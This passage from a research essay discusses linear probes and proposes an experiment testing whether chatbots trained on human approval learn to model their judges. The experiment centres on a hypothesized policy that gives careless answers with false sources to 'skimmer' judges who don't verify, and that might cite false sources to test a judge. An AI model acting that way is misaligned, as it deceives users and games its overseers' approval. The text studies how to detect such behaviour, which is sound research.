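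A probe like this can reveal where a model's learned standard differs from the preferences it was trained on. But even a perfect probe would show only that the network encodes how well a text meets that standard. A network can encode that an answer is polite, and that polite answers score well, without encoding anything about who scores them or why.

Probes for user traits look more promising at first. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes linear probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activity of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an older Meta chatbot. The researchers trained the probes on several thousand synthetic conversations per trait, and the probes scored very highly.

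*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious. Its re-analysis predicted the same traits from short sequences of words and letters in the conversations, without using any language model:

| User trait | Probe on the network | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 |

In Sokoban, the one-square probes scored far better on the agent's memory than on the raw board. Here the comparable gap almost disappears. The chatbot may still have a model of its users, but these scores can't establish that, because the probes could be detecting the words themselves. A better test would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the trait.

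*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports a weaker but positive result for newer models. In some of the later layers, its probes on Gemma and Llama models beat two baselines, random guessing and always choosing the largest group. The exception was predicting education from Gemma on one of the two datasets. These baselines are much easier to beat than one based on wording, so the result has the same problem. None of this work on user traits shows that reinforcement learning put the information in the models.

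### Running the Sokoban test on a policy and its judges

The procedure that worked in Sokoban, probing for a fact and then changing it, could also be used with human judges. The hard part is choosing a trait that the policy can't infer from the judge's first message or from its own earlier training on text.

Suppose people judge a chatbot's answers to factual questions, and each answer cites a source. The researchers randomly assign half of the judges to be checkers, who look up every source, and half to be skimmers, who don't. After each answer, the judge can reply only "accept" or "reject". Because the assignment is random, the first message doesn't reveal a judge's group. An "accept" after a false source suggests that the judge is a skimmer, but an "accept" after a true one is little evidence either way, so to identify the group well, the chatbot's policy has to relate the judge's reactions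 to its own answers.

The next step is to compare the policy before training on approval, the same policy afterwards, and a copy trained for just as long on something that involves no judge, such as proofs checked by a program. All three networks should read the same recorded conversations, so that none has the advantage of steering its own conversations. The researchers would train a new probe for each network to predict whether the judge is a checker. The probe should start at 50%, improve as the reactions come in, and beat a predictor that sees only the words.

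Researchers should also confirm that training changed the network's activity at all. A preliminary experiment in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) included several models trained with reinforcement learning alone. On the test prompts, their activity was almost identical to that of the original models, and the original probe's score changed by at most 0.002. Comparing networks like these could wrongly suggest that reward never teaches a model anything.

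If the probe improves, the researchers can replace the pattern for "checker" with the one for "skimmer" partway through a conversation with a checker. A policy that uses this information should then become less careful about its sources, and random patterns of the same size should have much less effect.

Even then, the policy might have only a habit for each type of judge. To test whether it predicts the consequences of its answers, the researchers could tell it that a colleague will now check every source before a skimmer's approval counts. If it does predict them, it should immediately become careful with skimmers too, and swapping the two patterns should then make little difference. A policy with fixed habits would keep giving skimmers careless answers.

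Finally, the researchers would repeat the training under different conditions. They could vary the horizon by rewarding either each reply separately or the whole conversation. They could also vary the policies' influence over the judge by letting some talk to it and showing others its reactions to a different chatbot. The second group would get evidence about the judge but couldn't test it, for instance by citing a false source to see how it reacts.

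If the lessons from the earlier agents apply here, the probe should improve most for policies that talk to their judges and earn reward over whole conversations. Influence may matter less here than in the kitchen game, because a policy can earn more reward by fitting its answers to the judge even if it can't affect what the judge reveals. The longer training also has to work, and Williams and colleagues found it difficult.

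The possible results would mean quite different things:

| Probe | Intervention | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Improves only with training on approval | Redirects the policy's answers | Training produced information about the judge, and the policy uses it |
| Equally good before training | Redirects answers only after training | The policy could already identify the judge, and training connected this to its choices |
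| Improves with either kind of training | Redirects answers | Training made the network better at following conversations in general |
| Improves only with training on approval | Does no more than random changes | The network has the information but may not use it |
| Never beats the wording | Does no more than random changes | The policy relies on simple habits, or stores the trait in a form the probe can't read |

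The result in the first row would be good evidence that the policy has acquired a model of the judge's present type. Adjusting immediately to the news about the colleague as well would be evidence that the policy predicts how its answers will turn out. The second row seems the most likely outcome for an ordinary trait such as impatience, which appears often in a language model's training data. That is a reason to begin with artificial traits like those of the checkers and skimmers, even though they tell us less about everyday users.

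The last row would count against an acquired model only if the policy had clearly learned to treat the two groups differently, because training would not push a policy to tell them apart if doing so didn't increase its reward. The researchers would also need to run the same probes and interventions on a network they had deliberately trained to identify checkers. If the methods failed there as well, the negative result would more likely reflect a weakness in the methods than the absence of a model in the policy.
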